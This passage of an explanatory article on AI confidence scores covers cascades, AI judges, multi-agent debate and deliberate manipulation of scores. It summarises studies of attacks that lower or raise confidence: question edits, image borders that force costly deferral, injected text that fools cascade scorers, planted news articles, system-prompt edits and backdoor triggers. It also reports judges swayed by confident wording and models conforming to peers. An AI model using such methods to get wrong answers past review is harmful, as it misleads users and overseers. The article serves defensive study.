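- Mark doubtful answers clearly. If a low score is missing or hidden, people may treat a plain answer as a confident one.
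- Keep explanations short unless the extra text contains evidence that people can check. Length alone can make an answer seem more reliable.
- Give people something to do about a low score, such as opening a source or asking a colleague. Recognizing doubt didn't improve answers when people had no better alternative.
- Tell people when an answer turns out to be wrong, as soon as possible. If the real outcome will take months, a short practice session on questions with known answers may help, though this needs testing with realistic scores.
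- Keep the meaning of the score stable. If a model update changes it, recalibrate the score before users see it.

A test of a confidence display should count how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Average trust and total reliance can't show whether a change to the display helped.

Suppose that 80 out of 100 answers are right. With the old display, people accept 90% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones. With a new display, they accept 70% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. They therefore accept 5 fewer wrong answers but reject 16 more right ones. The new display is worth using only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true for drug doses, but probably not for restaurant suggestions.

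## Whether other AI systems trust the confidence too much

A program can rely too heavily on a confidence score, just as a person can. People often learn to discount a misleading score once they see which answers were wrong, but a program with a fixed rule repeats the same mistake until someone changes the rule. Language models that read another model's answer are harder to predict, because they respond to its wording, its source and how many others agree with it.

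### Cascades and thresholds

In a cascade, a cheap model answers first. The system uses that answer if its confidence score reaches a threshold, and otherwise sends the question to a stronger model or a person. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies cascades to AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers.

The best threshold for accepting a model's answer, rather than passing the question to a stronger model, depends on how much mistakes cost. Suppose a wrong answer costs $10, and the stronger model costs 50 cents per question and is wrong 5% of the time. Passing a question on then costs 0.50 + 0.05 × 10 = $1 on average. Accepting an answer with a chance p of being right costs 10 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than $1 when p is above 90%, so the threshold should be 90%. Lin and colleagues explain that the case for such a threshold depends on the score being calibrated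 and the decision having only one step.

The scores in the earlier 100-answer example aren't calibrated. A 90% threshold accepts the 60 answers that scored 95%. At that score, 3 of them should be wrong, but 12 are. At the prices above, those errors cost $120 and passing on the other 40 questions costs $40, or $160 in total. Sending every question to the stronger model would have cost $100. Recalibration would lower the 95% scores to about 80%, and the cascade would then correctly pass on all 100 questions.

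This calculation assumes that the stronger model has the same 5% error rate on every question. The questions it receives may be harder than average, so designers should measure its accuracy on those. They should also grade a sample of the accepted answers, because calibration error can be low on average but large just above the threshold. An attacker who can raise the score can also get a wrong answer accepted.

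### Errors over several steps

Overconfidence does more damage when an agent has to complete several steps. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and the agent states 95% confidence in each. Multiplying the scores gives 0.95¹⁰, or a 60% chance of success. If each step succeeds only 80% of the time, the chance is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. An error of 15 percentage points per step becomes an error of 49 points for the whole task.

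Both results assume that the steps succeed or fail independently. Lin and colleagues show why this matters with two steps that each succeed half the time. If both succeed when the same coin lands heads, the chance that both succeed is 50%. If one needs heads and the other needs tails, it is 0%. Multiplying gives 25% in both cases. The general formula for two steps is:

chance that both succeed = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

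Here r is the correlation between the two outcomes. With two steps that are each right 80% of the time and a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 72%. With ten steps, the possible range is much wider:

| Accuracy of each step | Chance that all ten succeed, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 50% | 95% |
| 80% | 11% | 0% | 80% |

In ALFWorld, a simulated environment where agents act and observe the results, Lin and colleagues found that both models they tested were more likely to succeed at a step if they had succeeded at earlier ones. Multiplying the steps' real accuracies therefore underestimated how often all the steps succeeded. Overconfident scores raise the estimate. The two errors can partly cancel, so a product of step scores can look accurate on one task and fail on another.

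The calculation also assumes that the agent can't repair a failed step. If it notices half its failures and retries those steps once, with the same 80% accuracy, each step succeeds 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 88% of the time, and the chance of completing all ten rises from 11% to 28%.

Grading complete runs and calibrating a score for the whole task is more reliable. The agent's stated confidence may add little to such a score. In tests with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Averaging over all stages of the runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the late stages.

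Even with an accurate confidence estimate, an agent needs a threshold below which it stops and asks for help. The threshold should be higher for sending an email than for opening a file, even if both actions have the same chance of being wrong, because an email sent to the wrong person is harder to undo.

### AI judges and confident wording

AI judges read the answer itself, so its tone can affect their verdicts. Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, tested this by adding phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing their content. The judges also saw the correct answer, so they had no need to rely on tone. The table shows how often they accepted answers written by GPT-4:

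| Judge | Right answers: plain | Certain | Doubtful | Wrong answers: plain | Certain | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 16.7% | 11.4% |

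Most AI judges preferred answers without phrases of certainty or doubt. Phrases of certainty didn't make the judges more likely to accept an answer, and the largest effect was a penalty for doubt. The share of correct answers that GPT-4o accepted fell by 19 percentage points when the answers sounded doubtful. Human graders with the same reference answers were right about 87% of the time regardless of the wording.

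Judges were also most accurate with plain wording when they had to choose between two answers. With both answers worded plainly, Llama 3 8B chose the right one 77.0% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 67.4% when only the right answer sounded certain and to 46.8% when only the right answer sounded doubtful. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 52.2%, when the right answer sounded doubtful and the wrong one sounded certain. GPT-4o's accuracy varied much less. It was 93.3% with plain wording and at least 88.3% with every other combination.

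The penalty can also reverse a comparison between models. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers, Llama preferred them only 22.8% of the time. A developer who relied on this judge would get better ratings by hiding a model's doubts. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* that models trained on a biased judge's ratings can learn to exploit its biases. They list a preference for assertive answers among 12 biases. They reduced these biases by training judges on examples with misleading cues.

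These judges are now old, but newer ones can also be swayed. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of the candidate answers more assertive and found that the effect depended on the judging prompt. With the standard prompt, judges were about 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to choose the assertive answer. The shift was 2 points or less with the most resistant prompt and 8 to 14 points with the most vulnerable one.

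*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested a wider range of biases, including those caused by an answer's position and emotional tone. Misleading cues changed a median of 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for judges from 2026, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. These figures don't isolate the effect of expressed certainty, but they give little reason to assume that a newer judge resists it. To check a judge, users can have it grade the same answers with and without confident phrases and count how many verdicts change.

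### Models that see other answers

A confident claim can also sway a model that is answering a question itself. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 open models about 42,600 factual questions and added a user's opinion, worded in 21 ways. How confident the user sounded was one of the three features that mattered most. The models were least influenced by "I am not very sure that the answer is X", whether X was right or wrong.

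This experiment varied confidence itself, but a user expressed it in a phrase. A right answer attributed to ChatGPT improved accuracy less than one attributed to any other outside source, such as a friend, an expert or an article. The wording with the largest effect was "we think the answer is X", which lowered accuracy by 29 points, to 28%, when X was wrong.

Opinions also changed the models' own confidence scores. On the hardest questions, a wrong opinion raised the average logprob of the response by 0.062, equivalent to multiplying each token's probability by about 1.06. The increase is small, but it means a wrong opinion could raise the confidence score that another program reads.

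In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) varied how many simulated peers committed to an answer. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 questions, saw replies from six of these peers and answered again. Some peers chose an answer, half of them right and half wrong, and the rest said something like "I am not sure".

On average, the models changed their answer 25.3% of the time when no peer committed and 34.9% when all six did. The change differed greatly between models, with the rate rising from 7.4% to 31.4% for Qwen2.5 7B but falling from 44.0% to 39.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. This is only indirect evidence about confidence, because each additional peer that committed also showed the model another answer.

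Agreement among peers had a much larger effect. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, models abandoned a right answer 62.9% of the time, up from 15.6% when the peers disagreed. When all six gave the right answer, models corrected a wrong one 51.5% of the time, up from 32.7%. The gap between these harmful and helpful effects may be partly because the questions a model first gets wrong are harder. Asking models to reason step by step or reflect on their answer did not reliably prevent the harmful changes while keeping the helpful ones.

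Two other studies varied the source's authority rather than its confidence. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models that nine experts or nine other language models had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. On reading comprehension, the models followed a wrong answer 36.5% of the time when it was attributed to experts and 16.0% of the time when it was attributed to other language models. Without advice, they were wrong on about 10% to 12% of these questions, so the supposed agreement of other models added only about 5 percentage points.

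An AI judge with access to evidence can still be misled by false authority. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that a database transfer had moved all 200 rows. It still lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.70 and failed the run because of a false note to the contrary from an "expert".

None of these studies changed the numerical confidence score attached to another model's answer while keeping everything else the same. Debate experiments come closer, because models see one another's scores and can revise their answers.

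### When sharing confidence helps

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, had pairs of models answer a question, exchange reasons and revise their answers over two more rounds. They compared debates with and without confidence scores, and the prompts for debates with scores told the models to pay special attention to them. These are the final accuracies for GPT-4o mini and Phi-4, with Platt scaling as the correction:

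| Questions | No scores | Raw token scores | Corrected token scores | Raw stated confidence | Corrected stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long calculations | 69.3% | 69.4% | 74.7% | 70.8% | 73.0% |
| Mixed reasoning | 73.8% | 77.8% | 77.7% | 76.0% | 78.1% |
| Academic subjects | 80.5% | 80.1% | 83.5% | 82.9% | 83.4% |
| Math | 75.5% | 78.4% | 78.5% | 78.4% | 78.4% |

Scores usually helped, and correcting them helped most on the long calculations. But adding scores changed the debates in two ways. The models could read them, and the system used them to choose the more confident model's final answer instead of breaking ties at random. Results from GPT-4o mini's debates with Llama 3.1 70B suggest that reading the scores mattered too. On academic subjects, corrected token scores raised the two models' own final accuracy by about 4 points on average and the system's by 5.

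The results also show that raw scores can mislead. GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 debated questions on academic subjects. When they still disagreed after one round and only one was right, that model had the higher raw token score just 27% of the time. With corrected scores, this rose to 57.5%. The same score may mean different things for different models, so each model's scores need separate correction before anyone compares them.

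Weighting answers by confidence helps only if the scores track correctness. Suppose two of five models have the right answer. If each answer counts equally, the right one gets 40% of the weight. If answers are weighted by confidence, and the right ones have a score of 8 out of 10 and the wrong ones have 4, the right answer gets 16 ÷ 28 = 57%. If the right ones have 4 and the wrong ones have 8, it gets only 8 ÷ 32 = 25%.

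*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proved a general version of this result. In its mathematical model, a debate that doesn't use confidence scores leaves the expected belief in the right answer unchanged from round to round. Weighting answers by confidence raises that belief if more confident answers are more likely to be right.

They then trained two small models to state calibrated confidence and to use the scores of others. Each debate used five copies of one model. These are the average accuracies on six sets of questions:

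| Model | Debate without confidence | Majority vote, no debate | Debate with trained confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.3% | 74.3% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 68.5% | 70.9% |

Some of the gain could come from the extra training instead of the confidence scores, so the researchers also trained models to combine answers without confidence scores. In debates that began with more varied answers, adding the scores to the training raised average accuracy by about 2 points for Qwen and 1 for Llama. The scores therefore seem to help only slightly.

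### When sharing confidence doesn't help

The benefit doesn't extend to every task. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, repeated Lin and Hooi's method with other pairs of open models. They measured accuracy with weighted F1, which penalizes both missed and false labels. Debate with shared scores beat the better single model by about 4 points on academic subjects, but trailed it by about 3 to 8 points on yes-or-no reading questions, hate speech and two tests of identifying a writer's position.

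Debate without scores had almost the same gains and losses, so the scores neither caused the losses nor prevented them. Elahi and colleagues point out that the tasks with losses are more ambiguous than factual questions, so debate may do less to reveal the right answer.

Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a fixed formula for weighing other models' confidence. Seven copies of a model judged whether news claims were false, with each answer weighted by its stated confidence. The researchers also varied how much weight each copy gave its own answer. When all seven GPT-4o copies could see one another, accuracy was:

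- 76% with no confidence weighting.
- 74% when each copy used only the others' weighted answers.
- 85% when it gave its own answer a weight of 0.75 and the others 0.25.
- 80% when it used only its own answer.

The best setting depended on not trusting the others too much. The researchers found that denser connections made the group agree faster but also made it more likely to settle confidently on a wrong answer. They report only that standard errors were below 9 points, so the smaller differences in the list could be due to chance.

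### Combining two scores into one

A system that uses several models often needs one score for the final answer. If two models give the same answer with scores of c₁ and c₂, and their errors are independent, Elahi and colleagues combine the scores like this:

combined score = c₁c₂ ÷ (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂))

Combining two scores of 80% as if they were independent gives 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04) = 94%. But models often make the same mistakes, especially after reading each other's arguments, so the second score often adds less evidence than the formula assumes. Lin and colleagues add that similar training can also produce a false consensus.

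Elahi and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the combined log-odds by a number fitted on graded answers. This multiplier was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. At the median, two scores of 80% combine to 86% instead of 94%. In their main method, the correction cut expected calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 for token scores and from 0.112 to 0.063 for stated confidence, with almost no effect on the ranking of answers.

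Adding more models doesn't solve the problem if they share the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority votes among AI judges did not reliably improve accuracy because the judges shared errors. The study varied the number of votes, not their confidence, but shared errors also make a combined confidence score too high. Designers should therefore fit and test the final score on the complete system's answers, even if each model's own score is well calibrated.

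## How confidence scores can be manipulated on purpose

When a confidence score determines what happens to an answer, some people gain from changing the score. A company might raise the score of a wrong but flattering answer so that it passes without review. A customer might lower scores so that the most expensive model handles every question. Lowering scores also sends good answers to reviewers or makes people distrust them.

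Accuracy tests can miss this, because a score can change while the answer stays the same. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, worked out how bad the damage can get. They studied image classifiers, which give each possible label a probability, and altered images slightly to change the confidence but not the label. In the worst case, every wrong answer scores 100% and every right answer gets the lowest score at which it still comes first, just above 1 ÷ K when there are K options. If the accuracy is q, the expected calibration error (ECE) approaches:

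q × (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q/K

With four options and 80% accuracy, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8. The model is as accurate as before, but every wrong answer now has a higher confidence score than every right one. The attacks worked well on real classifiers, and the defences, including recalibration and special training, left serious errors.

With language models, what an attacker can do depends on which part of the system they control.

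### Users who edit the question

A user can attack a model's stated confidence just by trying many versions of a question and reading the scores. Obadinma and Zhu (2025) automated this search in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, mainly on Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5. Their software made small edits to the questions, such as typos, synonyms and swapped words, and looked for versions that lowered the score. They used 200 questions from each of three sets, covering medicine, common misconceptions and yes-or-no reasoning.

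Replacing, swapping or deleting words lowered average confidence by 7.6 percentage points. Confidence fell on 42.5% of questions, and the average drop on those questions was 17.6 points. The largest average drop, about 30 points, occurred when the questions contained typos and GPT-3.5 had to rate its confidence in every step of its reasoning. When GPT-3.5 gave only an answer and one confidence percentage, word edits lowered its average confidence by about 1 point.

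The word edits also changed 42% of the answers that were originally right and 74% of those that were originally wrong, so many of the lower scores are for different answers than the original ones. Part of the drop may also come from ordinary sensitivity to wording, since a search that tries many versions will find some with low scores.

Both models are old. In smaller tests on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, average confidence fell by 4 to 7 points. The results show that the weakness exists, but not how large it is in current models.

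A score that stays stable under these edits isn't necessarily reliable. As Obadinma and Zhu deleted more of the most important words from each question, the answers changed more often, but average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level, even with most of the question gone.

All of these attacks lowered confidence. Obadinma and Zhu argue that attacks to raise it can change scores less, because models already give high scores. An average score of 95% can rise by only 5 points. But an attacker may care about a single wrong answer, and a score of 60% on that answer can still rise by 40 points.

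An attacker can also make the answer wrong and leave the score high. Obadinma and Zhu tested existing text attacks that target accuracy, and these attacks lowered stated confidence by at most 5%. The models made more mistakes with nearly the same confidence, which can do as much harm as raising the score. Seo and colleagues found some direct evidence that scores can be raised, as a user's wrong opinion slightly increased the models' token scores.

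### Users who exploit a cascade

A cascade sends a question to a stronger model when a cheap model's confidence is low, so users who want the stronger model have a reason to lower the score. In *FORCED DEFERRAL*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) lowered it by adding a specially computed border to the images in multiple-choice questions. The border made the cheap model less confident but left the picture readable, so the stronger model could still answer.

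To compute the border, an attacker needs the raw outputs of the cheap model or a similar one, which are available if the model is open. The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold or which confidence score the cascade uses, and the same border works on new images. On academic questions with images, it lowered three kinds of score:

| Average score | Gemma 4 E2B: normal | With border | Qwen3-VL 2B: normal | With border |
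|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen option | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Token score for the whole response | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Word overlap between repeated responses | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

In most tests, the cascades then sent nearly every question to the stronger model. Suppose the cheap model costs 1 cent per question, the stronger one costs 20 cents, and the cascade normally sends on 10% of questions. The average cost is 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 cents per question. If every question goes to the stronger model, the cost rises to 21 cents, 1 cent more than using the stronger model alone.

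The provider pays the extra cost, and the user gets better answers. In one test, a Gemma cascade set to refer 10% of questions was right 74% of the time without the border and 90% of the time with it.

Liu and colleagues tried three simple defences: compressing the image, adding noise and reducing the number of colors. Compression helped most, but none of them reliably restored normal behavior.

Other attacks make a cascade accept a weak model's mistakes. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) attacked cascades in which a separate small model scores the first model's answer. They added text to the questions, computed with full access to both the answering model and the scoring model. These are the results for one cascade that classified headlines:

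| Measure | Normal | With added text |
|---|---|---|
| First model's accuracy | 48% | 16% |
| Scoring model's correct decisions | 86.5% | 18% |
| Stronger model's accuracy | 76% | 63% |
| Whole cascade's accuracy | 78% | 21% |

The stronger model could still answer 63% of the altered questions correctly, but few of those questions reached it because the scoring model accepted so many wrong answers. Across all the tests, accuracy fell by up to 84.6% of its original value. Attacks meant to cause needless referrals to the stronger model raised token costs by up to 148.9%.

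Attackers who don't have access to a cascade can reuse text computed for another one. On three cascades built from commercial models, reused text lowered accuracy from 91–94% to 74–76%.

Filters that look for unusual text helped only partly. On the headlines, an attack cut accuracy from 78% to 23%, and filtering brought it back up to only 41.5% to 50%. Stricter filters stopped more attacks but interfered with normal use. The strictest version of one filter stopped 77% to 81% of attacks and acted on 46% of harmless inputs.

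### Authors of documents the model reads

Many systems give a model search results, emails or files along with the question. Anyone who writes one of these documents can try to influence the answer and its confidence score without using the system.

Sarfati and colleagues tested this with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, the forecasting model from their temperature tests. For each of 489 questions, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one misleading news article, and the researchers added it to the genuine articles. They then checked whether the forecast shifted and whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the misleading article.

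| Effect of the planted article | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Forecast adopted it, reasoning cited it | 81.2% |
| Forecast adopted it, reasoning didn't mention it | 2.5% |
| Reasoning mentioned it, forecast resisted it | 14.7% |

The model treated almost any plausible article as strong evidence. It usually cited the article, so a reader who checked the reasoning could have found the false source.

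The test probably overstates the risk from a single false article on the open web, because the researchers put the article directly into the prompt. A real attacker would first need the search system to select it. The test may also understate how often the influence is hidden, because the researchers counted the article as cited if any one of the three responses to a question mentioned it.

Influence was harder to see in tests that removed genuine articles one at a time. In 460 of 1,303 cases, removing an article moved the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning showed no change beyond normal variation. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 2.5% for planted articles because the two tests counted different things.

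An internal probe gave better warning. It moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of cases across both experiments, and in 78.5% of the 107 hidden changes. But the probe requires the model's weights, and it detects influence only by comparing runs with and without an article, so it can't identify a planted article from a single run.

*JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that thresholds on confidence scores didn't reliably screen out answers steered by text added to the evidence.

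### Operators who write the instructions

Whoever runs a system usually writes a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before every conversation. Anyone who can edit this prompt, including an intruder, can change the confidence scores for all users at once.

Obadinma and Zhu searched for words that would lower stated confidence when added to the system prompt. They needed only the model's written scores to run the search, and they could then reuse the words with other questions. The table shows the average drop in confidence, in percentage points:

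| Added to the system prompt | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random words about confidence | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Words chosen by the search | 10.3 | 1.6 |
| More natural text chosen by a similar search | 3.4 | 6.7 |

Llama had the largest average drop in confidence on any question set, at 29.5 points. The added words also changed 56% of its originally right answers, but random words changed 45%. Most of the answer changes may therefore come from clutter in the prompt, and only the lower confidence clearly comes from the search.

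An operator can change the scores without running a search. When Obadinma and Zhu added phrases that openly asked models to be more or less confident, the scores changed a great deal. An operator can also inflate agreement scores by lowering the sampling temperature.

Prompts can aim to raise confidence too. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025), a language model repeatedly rewrote an instruction placed before each question, with the goal of making another model assert high confidence in every answer, right or wrong. If such an instruction worked perfectly, the score would be useless for finding errors.

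People who control how a model generates text can also change its token scores by changing the wording of its reasoning. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that suppressing certain phrases in the reasoning changed the confidence computed from output probabilities. Some phrases linked to higher confidence, such as "maybe", sound doubtful, so a reader can't easily tell from the reasoning how its wording affected the score.

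Most defences failed against the more natural system-prompt text. Obadinma and Zhu tried paraphrasing the prompt and making small random changes to it. Neither reliably removed the effect, and both changed the scores of harmless prompts. Paraphrasing changed the score for 34% to 92% of harmless prompts, depending on the questions and how the model was asked for its confidence. Two filters for detecting suspicious text usually missed most of the successful attacks.

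### People who train or modify the model

Whoever trains a model has the most control over its confidence scores. Ordinary training can make a model overconfident by accident, and someone who wants misleading scores can train for them deliberately.

In an early demonstration, *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) manipulated confidence scores using a hidden trigger, a feature of the input that makes a model behave differently. They trained four open models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The training moved the options' probabilities closer together when the trigger was present, but kept the original answer slightly ahead. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally.

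Most of the questions had six options. Suppose a model normally gives its answer a 90% probability and the other five options 2% each. If the trigger makes the options almost equal, the answer's token score falls to about 17%, and the entropy rises from 0.49 to nearly 1.79 nats. The answer doesn't change, so a test that records only accuracy would miss the difference.

With the simplest kind of trigger, the attack succeeded on 100% of questions for three models and 97.2% for the fourth. Any increase in uncertainty counted as a success, so these rates don't measure how large the increases were. The attack also worked on medical questions that weren't part of the training, although the success rate for Mistral 7B fell to 57.2%.

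Zeng and colleagues tested only triggers that lower confidence. Their training method can use any set of probabilities as its target, so a trigger that raises confidence also seems possible.

The study tested three defences on Mistral 7B: further training on clean data, removing suspicious words from the input, and deleting some of the model's smallest weights. It concluded that the threat calls for further work on defences. The study covers small models from 2024 and multiple-choice answers, so it can't show how common such triggers are in models that people download.

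Someone with access to a model's weights may be able to manipulate its confidence scores without retraining it. *Wired for Overconfidence* traced inflated stated confidence in two models to a small set of internal components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Changing the activity of these components while the model ran made its scores better calibrated. Someone could presumably use the same access to make calibration worse, but the paper didn't test this.

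### Checks for people who use the scores

None of the defences in these studies fully solved the problem. The results still suggest some practical checks, most of which are untested as protection against attacks:

- Test the score threshold on altered inputs as well as normal ones. Count the wrong answers that pass and the extra referrals, and repeat the test on the exact task after every model update, as Birur and colleagues recommend. This measures the risk but doesn't reduce it.
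- Compare scores that are as independent as possible, ideally from different models. The border in Liu and colleagues' study lowered both token scores and the overlap between repeated responses, so comparing two scores from one model may reveal nothing. Obadinma and Zhu did find that attacks widened the gap between stated confidence and token probabilities. A sudden gap could therefore be a warning sign, but the studies didn't test such an alarm.
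- For important decisions, remove the outside documents one at a time and see whether the answer or score changes. With ten documents, this takes ten extra runs. A change is a reason to read the document, since genuine evidence also moves the score. Sarfati and colleagues used this method to study influence, but they didn't test it as a way to catch planted articles.
- Track how often a cascade refers each user's questions to the stronger model. If it normally refers 10% and the questions are unrelated, the chance that ten in a row all go to the stronger model is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. A user with ten hard questions could still trigger the alarm honestly, so it should lead to a closer look or a spending limit. This is also untested.
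- Restrict who can edit the system prompt, and keep a set of graded questions to rerun after any change to the prompt, settings or model. This can reveal a broad change in the scores. It will probably miss a hidden trigger, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.
- Have people grade a random sample of accepted answers, chosen without using the score. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95% chance of including at least one error. An attacker can't avoid the sample by raising the score, but an attack on a single decision would probably escape it.
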